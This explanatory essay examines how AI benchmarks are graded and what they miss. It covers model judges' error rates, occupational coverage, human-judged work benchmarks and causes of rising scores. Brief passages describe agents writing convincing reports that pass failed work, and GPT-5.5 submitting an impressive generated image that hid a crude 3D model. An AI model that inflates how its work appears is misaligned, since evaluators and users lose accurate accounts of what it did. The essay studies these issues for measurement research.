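Sun and colleagues also compared judges with the grading programs of three existing benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the programs on close to 90% of phone verdicts but disagreed on roughly a quarter of desktop verdicts. The researchers attribute the lower desktop agreement mainly to lenient judges. But the programs also make mistakes, so the judges may have been right in some of the disagreements.

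Model judges can also be lenient about code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 solutions that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Of these, 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong solutions at low effort and 45% at high effort. Across all models and effort settings, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong solutions but rejected only 9% of the correct ones.

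The labels in this study are open to dispute, though, because for 32 of the 55 solutions labeled wrong, the bug report may not require what the stronger test checks. The reviewer may therefore have been correct, rather than lenient, in accepting some of them.

Judges can also be too strict when they compare a response with an imperfect answer key. For *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a team at Meta used GPT-5.5 to compare agents' code with changes made by the company's programmers. Experts rated 58 of its verdicts and found 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. All five errors were rejections of code for tasks whose descriptions left out details that appeared in the human solution.

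The judge still needed the human solution to identify most of the failures it caught. In another experiment, the Meta team showed it only the task description and the agent's code, and pass rates for four models rose from 64–73% to 90–100%.

### How a judge's errors change the score

The effect of these errors can be calculated. Let t be the share of responses that are really good, a the share of good responses that the judge passes, and b the share of bad responses that it passes. Then

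reported score = t × a + (1 − t) × b

In OSReward, Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a grader, passed 91% of successful runs and 11% of failed ones. It would therefore give an agent that actually succeeds on 30% of tasks a score of about 35%. The small open model Qwen3-VL-30B passed nearly all successful runs but also 54% of failed ones, so it would give the same agent about 67%.

If designers know a and b, they can recover the true rate:

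t = (reported score − b) / (a − b)

For the first judge, the correction turns 35% back into 30%. But it works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new agent's runs. If the next agent is no more capable but writes more convincing reports, the judge might pass 20% of its failures instead of 11%. The agent's reported score would then be 41%, and the correction would lower it only to 38%, eight points above its true score of 30%.

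Rankings can be more reliable than absolute scores. In related benchmarks at Meta, replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge raised scores by about 11.5 points but left the agents in the same order. This happens when the judge's errors affect all the agents similarly. A judge that favours one agent's style could still change the order.

### When a judge can replace an expert

A model judge can replace an expert most safely when an expert has already worked out the answer. For example, on a Humanity's Last Exam question about hummingbird anatomy, the judge can check whether a model's number matches the specialist's without knowing any anatomy. If the answer key is wrong, it will mislead the judge, but it would also mislead a person who had only the key.

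Without a reliable answer key, a designer needs people to grade a sample of responses to check how good the model judge is. This can still be much cheaper than having people grade everything. In the earlier example, 40 models each answered 500 questions, and human grading at $50 a response cost $1 million. Opus 4.8 cost about 10 cents a run in OSReward, so it could grade all 20,000 responses for about $2,000. Having people grade 500 of them as a check would add $25,000.

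The $50 is realistic for work of this kind. Labelling and checking the OSReward runs took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run. METR paid roughly $60 an hour for human attempts at software tasks, and at that rate each run would cost about $47.

Validation also has to continue as new models appear. If the designer has people label 50 responses from each of the 40 models, the labels cost $100,000, a tenth of the cost of having people grade everything. With 50 labels, the standard error on a 90% agreement rate is about four points. A sample of that size is enough to detect that a judge has become much worse on a new model's responses, but not to decide between two models whose scores differ by two points.

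Human labels can also need checking. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded. Nearly all changed from success to failure, after the reasoning revealed a problem the annotators had missed, though some annotators may have just deferred to the verifier. The researchers also re-examined 30 runs that annotators on another project had labelled as successes and judged eight to be failures under their own rules, so experts have to agree on what counts as success before they can validate a judge.

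Designers can save money by having people review only the type of verdict, pass or fail, that a grader often gets wrong. In DynamicMCPBench, the program and the annotators disagreed on 256 of 975 verdicts, and in 230 of these the program failed work that the annotators passed. Reviewing only the program's 461 failures would have cut the disagreements from 256 (26% of verdicts) to 26 (under 3%), for about half the cost of reviewing everything. For SWE-bench, METR's results suggest concentrating review on the passes instead.

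## What benchmark tasks leave out of real work

Better graders score a benchmark's tasks more accurately, but they can't measure how well models do work that nobody has turned into a task. Researchers have looked for this missing work by comparing benchmarks with records of the jobs people do.

### Where 43 benchmarks put their tasks

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) classifies tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks using O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve. Many of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks are much alike, so the researchers drew small batches from each large benchmark until new batches stopped adding new kinds of work. This left 10,288 examples.

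GPT-5 then matched each example to the occupations and skills it involves. A request to write a sorting program, for instance, matches the work of maintaining software and the skill of working with computers. One example can match several occupations. People who checked a sample agreed with about nine in ten of the labels.

*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the research, counts 8,622 examples in computing and mathematics, the largest group, or about 45% of the 19,179 matches in the paper. That share is approximate because the summary and the paper give different counts for management. Wang and colleagues put management at 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering at 0.7% and legal work at 0.3%. People in these fields work mostly on computers, so the need for physical labour can't explain the low numbers.

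According to the paper, computing and mathematics account for 7.6% of US employment, but official figures suggest 3.4%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025) counts 154.2 million jobs, including 5.2 million in computing and mathematics. The researchers may have counted only digital work in what they call total employment, since 5.2 million is 7.6% of about 68 million. Benchmarks overrepresent computing about sixfold by the paper's figure and thirteenfold by the official one. Managers hold 7.1% of US jobs, about five times their share of the benchmark examples.

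Most benchmark examples involve getting information or working with computers, while few involve dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job.

These counts depend on which benchmarks Wang and colleagues chose. Most large benchmarks contributed about 300 examples, whether they had 700 tasks or 16,833, and eight of the 43 benchmarks were about software engineering. The researchers also left out tests that ask for a single answer, so an exam of legal questions wouldn't count as coverage of legal work. The counts also don't measure how much attention developers give each benchmark.

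A match also doesn't mean that a task resembles the job. An example can count as management work even if it is a small, tidy part of what a manager does, and 27% of the examples needed only one skill. Some labels are also debatable, since building a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing.

Benchmarks may not need to cover occupations in proportion to employment. The US has 2.2 million janitors and cleaners, and a test of software agents can measure little of their work. Better programming may also help agents with tasks in other fields. The criticism is stronger for management and law, where agents could plausibly do much of the work but few benchmarks test whether they can.

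Wang and colleagues argue that designers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. The counts are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because most benchmark designers know programming well, and that alone would produce many programming tasks.

### Messy tasks

A task can come from the right occupation and still leave out what makes the job hard. Kwa and colleagues at METR checked for this problem in the 170 tasks they used to measure time horizons, all of which a program can score. They rated all but a set of very short tasks on 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors, including whether the situation changes while the agent works, whether it can make an irreversible mistake, whether it has to coordinate with others in real time, and whether the instructions leave the scoring unclear.

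The average task had about three of the 16 factors, and none had more than eight. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

Models succeeded less often on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. If two tasks each take a person two hours but one has four more of these factors, its expected success rate is about 32 points lower. The factors may not cause all of this difference, since messy tasks can differ from tidy ones in other ways.

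METR then divided the tasks by length and messiness and compared models released between 2023 and 2025. Success rates were lower on the messier tasks, but they didn't rise noticeably more slowly than on the tidier ones. This gives some support to forecasts based on the trend. But the messier tasks were only moderately messy, so the comparison can't show whether models are improving as quickly at work with 12 of the messiness factors, or at work that no program can score.

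METR's *How does time horizon vary across domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other subjects. On software, mathematics and science questions, the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for agents that operate a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

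Even when horizons grow at similar rates, the delay can be long. If horizons double every four months, an agent whose horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter than the leaders' needs 21 to 27 months to reach their current level. Current models far exceed the 2025 figures, but the comparison still shows how much ability can vary between subjects. Most of its benchmarks were graded automatically, so it is better evidence about the effect of subject matter than about the effect of whether a program can check the work.

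### GDPval: experts compare the work

Some newer benchmarks take their tasks from paid work and use hired judges to grade the results. For GDPval, OpenAI chose nine sectors that contribute heavily to US GDP. Within each sector, according to Epoch AI, it selected the highest-earning occupations that people do mostly on computers. The resulting 44 occupations range from lawyers to real estate agents, with 30 tasks each. OpenAI has released five tasks per occupation, 220 in all.

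Professionals in each field created the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote. The model gets the request and a price list, looks up the relevant international standards on the web, and produces a spreadsheet.

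An expert in the occupation grades the model's work by comparing it with a professional's. The expert sees the request and both pieces of work, unlabelled, and picks the better one or calls a tie. This method can give credit for different ways of doing the job well, which an answer key usually can't.

In the first results, from September 2025, experts rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of the tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Brand and Burnham report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

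Since a tie counts as a success, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If it tied 14% of the time, it would win 43%, lose 43% and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that.

Human judges may also respond to presentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of the time when it submitted plain text, but 45% with Excel files and 48% with PowerPoint. Experts may have been rewarding good formatting, but the gap could also exist because the plain-text tasks were harder for the model.

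OpenAI also built an automated grader. It agreed with experts about 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. The gap is small partly because the experts disagreed so often. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* points out that OpenAI warns the grader can't fully replace human experts.

More recent scores come from GDPval-AA, a version that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs on the public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Under the standard Elo formula, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the leading models are nearly tied. Brand and Burnham explain that GDPval-AA uses a model judge to compare models with one another and leaves out the human work, so its scores don't measure how often a model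 matches a professional.

### The Remote Labor Index: projects that clients paid for

GDPval's experts devised their tasks for the benchmark. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI instead bought old projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, for an average of $41 each. The 240 projects cover 23 fields and, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000.

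Each project comes with the client's instructions, any files the freelancer received and the finished work. In one, the freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five short animations of its features. People compare an agent's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

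At launch in 2025, the best agent, from the company Manus, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Tech Brew (2025) reports that those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. So the agent succeeded mostly on cheaper work. The other agents, and often this one, failed in basic ways, by handing in empty or corrupt files or skipping parts of the instructions.

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

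Part of this rise comes from better testing conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety now gives agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises drafts. Because Fable 5 costs more to run, it also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software when it scored about 4%, so the models have probably improved a lot too.

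The Center for AI Safety tried to save money with a model judge. It set the judge's threshold so that its average score for four earlier models matched the human one, then used it on two newer models:

| Models | Automation rate, human judges | Automation rate, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models well but overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this, which takes the same computer skills that the agents lack.

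The projects also raise doubts about time horizons. Calculating a time horizon requires assuming that models do worse on tasks that take people longer, as they do in software. On the Remote Labor Index, models didn't succeed less often on projects that took people longer. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could write down quickly. A forecast based on the length of software tasks may therefore be of little use for predicting how models will do at freelance work in general.

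### Agents' Last Exam: real projects, graded by programs

Human judging is slow and expensive, and Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid it. Their benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including manufacturing, radiology and film production. More than 250 experts helped build it by contributing projects that had taken them days or weeks. About 150 of the tasks are public.

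The designers admit only tasks with a result that a program can check or a rubric tied to something observable. For example, they would reject a task to design a role-playing game with monsters, because it has no objective target, but would accept one to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps, characters and events. If an expert's only proposal for grading is to ask a model whether the result looks right, the designers send the task back for reworking. A minority of tasks still use a model as a judge, with narrow yes-or-no questions about things like a video clip.

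Most graders check a basic requirement first and measure quality only if the work meets it. In one task, an agent had to turn a recording into an orchestral score. It exported a music file, but the grader couldn't confirm the printed score or the screenshot that the task also required, so it gave the agent zero without checking the notes. A client would also have complained about the missing printed score, but might still have found the music file useful.

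In the first results, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. Sun and colleagues describe the hardest group as work on which most agents score 0%, so its low pass rates are partly due to how the group is defined, and the overall 24.0% is a better summary of the results.

Scores have since risen, though the newer ones include partial credit. LLM Reference's results page, *Agents' Last Exam*, listed a top score of 75.8 in November 2026 on a revised set of 122 tasks. With partial credit, the best agent in the original paper would have scored about 45, so the gain is smaller than a comparison with 24.0% suggests.

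### What these benchmarks still leave out

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks use paid work and human judges, but their tasks differ too much for either score to represent the share of remote work that AI can do. Most of GDPval is research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video and audio.

That leaning results from choosing work that is practical to grade. Brand and Burnham explain that judges had to be able to assess a project by looking at it or listening to it. Paying people to grade widens the range of tasks, but a benchmark still needs a finished product that a stranger can evaluate. A manager who spends a week settling a dispute between two teams may produce nothing for a judge to assess.

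The benchmarks also give an agent one set of instructions and grade the result. A freelancer normally asks the client questions and revises the work after comments. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply the files an agent needs and little else, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of a company's documents matter. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer benchmark of work in healthcare and finance. Clear instructions make grading fairer, but many real requests are vague.

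APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, adds some of the clutter of real work by surrounding the relevant files with unrelated ones. But its designers also used models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how much less the tasks resemble ordinary work as a result. The top score in February 2026 was 30%, and the clutter and the deliberate difficulty may each explain part of the remaining 70%.

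Small samples are another weakness. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, so a score near 50% for one occupation has a standard error of about nine percentage points. With only the five public tasks per occupation, the standard error is about 22 points. GDPval can therefore support a claim about its occupations as a group, but hardly one about a single occupation such as accountants. The public part of Agents' Last Exam has fewer than three tasks per field on average.

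These benchmarks broaden what researchers test. Wang and colleagues found that GDPval's 220 public tasks fall into 47.8% of the occupational categories they used, compared with 13.0% for SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks. Sun and colleagues listed 55 fields and found that GDPval has tasks in 16 of them and the Remote Labor Index in 14. Their own benchmark has tasks in all 55, but they drew up the list for that benchmark.

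### How training could hide the gap

If models were equally good at checkable and uncheckable work, a benchmark made only of checkable tasks would accurately measure their ability at both. Such a benchmark can become misleading if developers train models on the same kinds of tasks it contains.

This feedback between training and testing is the basis of METR's hypothesis about verifiable rewards. The amount by which a benchmark overstates a model's success at real work is

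overstatement = (checkable share of benchmark − checkable share of real work) × (success on checkable tasks − success on other tasks)

Suppose that 90% of a benchmark's tasks are checkable but only 20% of real work is. A model starts with 50% success on both checkable and uncheckable tasks, and training raises this to 90% on checkable tasks and 60% on the rest. The benchmark score rises from 50% to 87%, while success at real work rises from 50% to 66%. The benchmark score now overstates success at real work by 21 points, which is the difference in the share of checkable tasks (0.7) times the difference in success rates (30 points). Before training, the benchmark was just as narrow, but there was no overstatement because the model did equally well on both kinds of task.

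Developers build training tasks around benchmarks. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), which describes a model for long tasks and scientific work, reports using Agents' Last Exam as a guide for such tasks. The developers wrote a few dozen by hand, then had AI agents produce new versions while separate agents checked them. Keeping 90% of the exam private prevents training on the private tasks, but not on similar ones.

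Sun and colleagues argue that progress speeds up once a field has a widely used test with verifiable results, and they hope to see this in finance, law and manufacturing. If they are right, a broader benchmark would lead to models with broader abilities. But their exam includes only work with a checkable result, so it would steer developers towards that part of each profession.

Results from Sun and colleagues give the argument some support. Two leading models did well in computational mathematics and poorly in education, and the researchers suggest that training includes far more tasks close to coding than tasks from specialised professions. Agents also tended to write scripts even when a task called for graphical software. But both models did well in agriculture and environmental science, which are not obvious targets for training, and some fields may simply be harder than others.

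### Does other work improve more slowly?

If the feedback were strong, models would be worse at work that is hard to check and would improve at it more slowly. There is good evidence that they are worse at it, since they do worse on METR's messier tasks and maintainers reject much of their code that passes automatic tests.

The evidence of slower improvement is much weaker. METR found similar trends on messier and tidier tasks, and similar trends in computer use and software. Scores that depend on human judges have also risen quickly, from 47.6% to 74% on GDPval in about five months and from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index in under nine months.

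A larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It examined whether AI masters narrow groups of tasks in sudden jumps or improves gradually across many, and found mostly broad, gradual improvement. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI work on over 6,000 tasks based on O*NET. Because people rather than programs judged the work, the study tests the feedback argument better than another coding benchmark would. But it includes only tasks that a language model can attempt as text, so it leaves out much of the work on which AI may be improving most slowly.

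One explanation is that skills from checkable tasks carry over to other work. A model that learns to plan and catch its mistakes while programming may also write better reports. Developers can also use human ratings or model judges to reward work that no simple program can score. Both would weaken the feedback but not remove it.

Epoch AI instead says older benchmarks were so unlike real work because designers underestimated how quickly models would improve. They built cheap substitutes for tasks that seemed too hard for models. There was little point in paying an expert to judge a model's financial report when the model could barely write a paragraph.

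This explains why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared once agents could attempt whole projects. It also suggests that benchmarks will become more realistic as models improve, even if no one breaks the cycle of training and testing. But the two explanations are compatible. Designers may have chosen tasks that were easy to grade because they expected little of models, and developers may then have trained on similar tasks because the graders were available.

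Researchers could test how much the training matters by taking projects from the same occupation, dividing them by whether a program can check the result, and having people grade several generations of models on all of them. If the gap in grades between the two groups grew even though people found both equally difficult, that would strongly support the feedback argument. METR's messiness ratings are the closest to such a test so far, but every task in that comparison was scored automatically.

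## What happens to scores after release

The best scores on a new benchmark usually start to rise within months. Past scores show how large the rise is, but finding its cause takes further tests because several things can change between one model and the next. A developer may change the training data, the computing power, the tools and how long the model can think, and the organisers may replace some of the benchmark's items.

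### Three score histories

When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, o1 scored 8.0%. GPT-5 reached 25.3% that August, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. On the organisers' own leaderboard, which uses the same procedure for every model, the top score that autumn was 54.8%.

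The questions also changed. In September 2026, Phan and colleagues released HLE-Rolling, which includes a year of corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder ones. The corrections should raise scores and the harder questions should lower them. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam in its index of model ability with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on HLE-Diamond with 68%. GPT-6 Astra scored 64% and Fable 5.1 scored 60%. On the original exam with tools, Fable had led Astra 65% to 57%, so the change in questions and test conditions reversed their order.

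Refusals can also affect a score. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. If every refusal counted as a failure, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it answered.

Scores can climb steeply even on a benchmark whose tasks weren't selected for model failure. SWE-Bench Pro's designers took tasks from the records of software projects without this kind of selection. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the same 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. During that period, in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

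The nonprofit ARC Prize designs abstract puzzles that ordinary people can solve and that models, at first, mostly can't. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and that every task in the final set was solved by at least two of them. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per task. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), also from ARC Prize, reports that Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% by July 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 95.0% in September. The 24% isn't a fair starting point for these later scores, because the contest used a different private set of tasks and its entrants had far less computing power.

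ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. At its launch in spring 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8% until Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

Much of that last jump came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both:

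| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

OpenAI's announcement compares the 99.9% with 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, scores that predate ARC Prize's decision to report both harnesses. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort, so the most comparable Astra score is 54.8%. That is a gain of 24.6 points over Opus 5, which is large for two months but about a third of the 69.7-point gap in OpenAI's table.

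### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation for a rising score predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Greater ability | Similar gains on fresh items and on an unfiltered companion set from the same field |
| Return of lucky failures | The original adversary models also score higher when they retake the test |
| Memorised items | Gains on public items but not on held-out ones |
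| Training on similar tasks | Gains on held-out items in the same format, but not when the same skill appears in another format |
| Better tools | One model's score rises when only its tools change |

Chance explains little of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam, since the models that had screened every question still did very badly on the finished exam. A newer model could correctly answer questions that the screening models had missed by chance, but Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam, scored only 7.8%. SWE-Bench Pro didn't select tasks that models had failed, so chance failures during selection can't explain any rise in its scores.

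Luck matters more for tasks that models can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four related versions. The five best models passed 96–98% of single attempts but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family, though they could pass at least one attempt in every family. A designer who kept the questions that a model failed in a single run would therefore collect many that the same model can pass on another try or in a slightly different wording.

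Testing for memorisation requires items that developers haven't seen. The private set for Humanity's Last Exam could be used for this, but Phan and colleagues don't report scores on it. They also took the harder questions for HLE-Rolling from their held-out questions, which leaves fewer for a future test.

A model that had memorised the exam's published answers should score higher with the original answer keys than with Alibaba's corrected ones, but all seven models scored much lower with the originals. This is good evidence against widespread memorisation by the models of early 2026, although some of the corrections changed the wording of the question as well as the key. It can't rule out memorisation by later models.

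ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that models had seen these vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second set using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

The old scores evidently did not predict success on new vulnerabilities well, either because the models had already been exposed to the old ones or because the new ones are harder. But Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 21.5 points on the old set to 33.5 on the new. Although memorisation may have inflated both models' old scores, it is a poor explanation for the improvement from one model to the next.

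Private tests can also leak when companies run them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the private questions. Demand for hidden items is growing anyway, and 60% of Artificial Analysis' index is now based on private test sets or held-out answers.

Keeping a benchmark's items private doesn't stop developers from training models on similar tasks. shash42 recommends imagining a model trained on such tasks until it scores 90%, then asking what it still couldn't do. PostTrainBench, which is meant to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, gives an agent ten hours and one graphics chip to improve a small language model. The two best agents usually look for worked answers from a stronger model and train the small model on them. This raises the score, but it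 wouldn't help a company improve a model that is already the strongest.

Comparing ARC-AGI-2 with ARC-AGI-3 comes close to isolating the effect of a new format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's games, while Opus 5 scored 90.4% and 30.2%. Training on puzzles may have raised both models' ARC-AGI-2 scores without much general benefit, or the models may have been worse at the exploration and planning over many moves that the games also require. A better experiment would test the same skill in a different format.

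Developers have tested how much tools raise scores, which is easy to do. Web search and code execution added eight points to Mythos Preview's score on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. It also had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had looked it up in such a source. Few of the eight points should therefore come from copied answers.

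Humanity's Last Exam seems to lack a companion set of questions that weren't filtered by model failure. If models gained 50 points on the exam and very little on a sample of ordinary expert questions, the exam would mostly be measuring progress on the unusual questions left after filtering. No one appears to have published such a comparison. The nearest resource is a Stanford database with item-by-item results for 19 models and systems on 1,792 of the exam's questions. It has no results for the models used to screen every question, and 61% of its entries are blank. Still, a researcher could match it with the list of corrected answer keys and check whether newer models give the wrong answers from the original key more often, as they would if they had memorised them.

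### Broken tasks and the rise on SWE-Bench Pro

A high score doesn't prove that a benchmark's tasks are sound. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. If that's right, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least about 75 broken ones (10.3% of the benchmark).

The same arithmetic limits how much of the rise the broken tasks can explain. Sound tasks make up 70% of the benchmark. The best early model scored 23.3%, so it solved at most a third of the sound tasks, even if all its passes were on them. The later model scored 80.3%, so it solved at least 72% of them, even if it also passed every broken task. Success on sound tasks rose by at least 39 percentage points, or at least 35 if 34.1% of tasks are broken, which is the engineers' higher figure. Models did pass many more sound tasks, but this doesn't show whether the cause was greater ability,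 memorisation or training on similar tasks.

### Why percentages have no natural scale

Even when a score rises entirely because models have become more capable, the size of the gain is hard to interpret because it depends on the mix of easy and hard items the designers chose. One small advance may raise the score by ten points if many items are similarly difficult, while the same gain may require several large advances if difficulty varies widely.

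CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions, shows how much the mix of easy and hard questions affects scores. Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models also solved the 30 removed questions, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%, and the gap between them would shrink from 11 points to six.

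The mix of subjects has a similar effect. Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on reasoning, but Opus scores 58% on knowledge and Astra scores 50%, so Opus leads by four points overall. Its lead would be more than six points if knowledge questions made up 80% of the set, and less than two if they made up 20%.

Sudden jumps in scores are ambiguous for the same reason. Epoch AI notes that Claude Mythos scored 80% on a test of reasoning over very long texts, where earlier models had scored below 40%. The model may have become much better at handling long texts in general, or it may have learned one skill that many of the questions require. If 60 of a test's 300 problems depend on a single technique, learning it could raise a model's score by 20 points.

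Percentages can still support a rough ranking, or show that a model has passed a milestone such as solving a task that none had solved before. But a score of 50% doesn't show that AI is halfway to expert ability. A fall in the yearly gain from 20 points to 10 doesn't show that progress is slowing either, because the easy items may have run out.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR's alternative is to rate each task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting an S-shaped curve to a model's results, with its success rate falling as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

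success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long a task takes a human, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With h at two hours and b at 1, the model passes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it scores 50%. If nine in ten tasks are the half-hour ones, it scores 74%, but its time horizon is still two hours.

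Gains measured in hours are also easier to interpret than gains in percentage points, because a doubled horizon means the model can do tasks twice as long with the same reliability. METR counts only a coherent piece of work as a single task, so a thousand separate one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks.

But estimates of human time also contain errors. METR takes the geometric mean of successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in an hour and another in four counts as two hours. Someone who gives up after eight hours doesn't affect the estimate, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR also says its times probably overstate what an expert needs, because the people it hires are new to the project. The estimates are closer to the time a freelancer or new employee would need than to the time needed by someone who knows the code.

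Task length is also only a loose guide to whether a model will succeed. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. At any given length, models succeed less often on messier tasks.

The relation between human completion time and model performance is even weaker across subjects. ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or ten minutes per game, and the leading models of spring 2026 scored below 1% on those games. The year before, GPT-5 was already completing two-hour software tasks. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A designer who measures difficulty in hours therefore still has to choose the subjects, and that choice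 can affect the result as much as the mix of easy and hard items affects a percentage score.

ARC-AGI-3 measures human performance in a different unit, the number of actions taken. ARC Prize tested about 500 people and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the reasoning-preserving harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even after the models learned to finish the games, but this turned out to be wrong within months.

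This baseline was affordable because the games are short. ARC Prize paid participants $115 a session, or about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. One attempt at a month-long software task would cost about $10,000, and a reliable estimate of how long the task takes requires several successful attempts.

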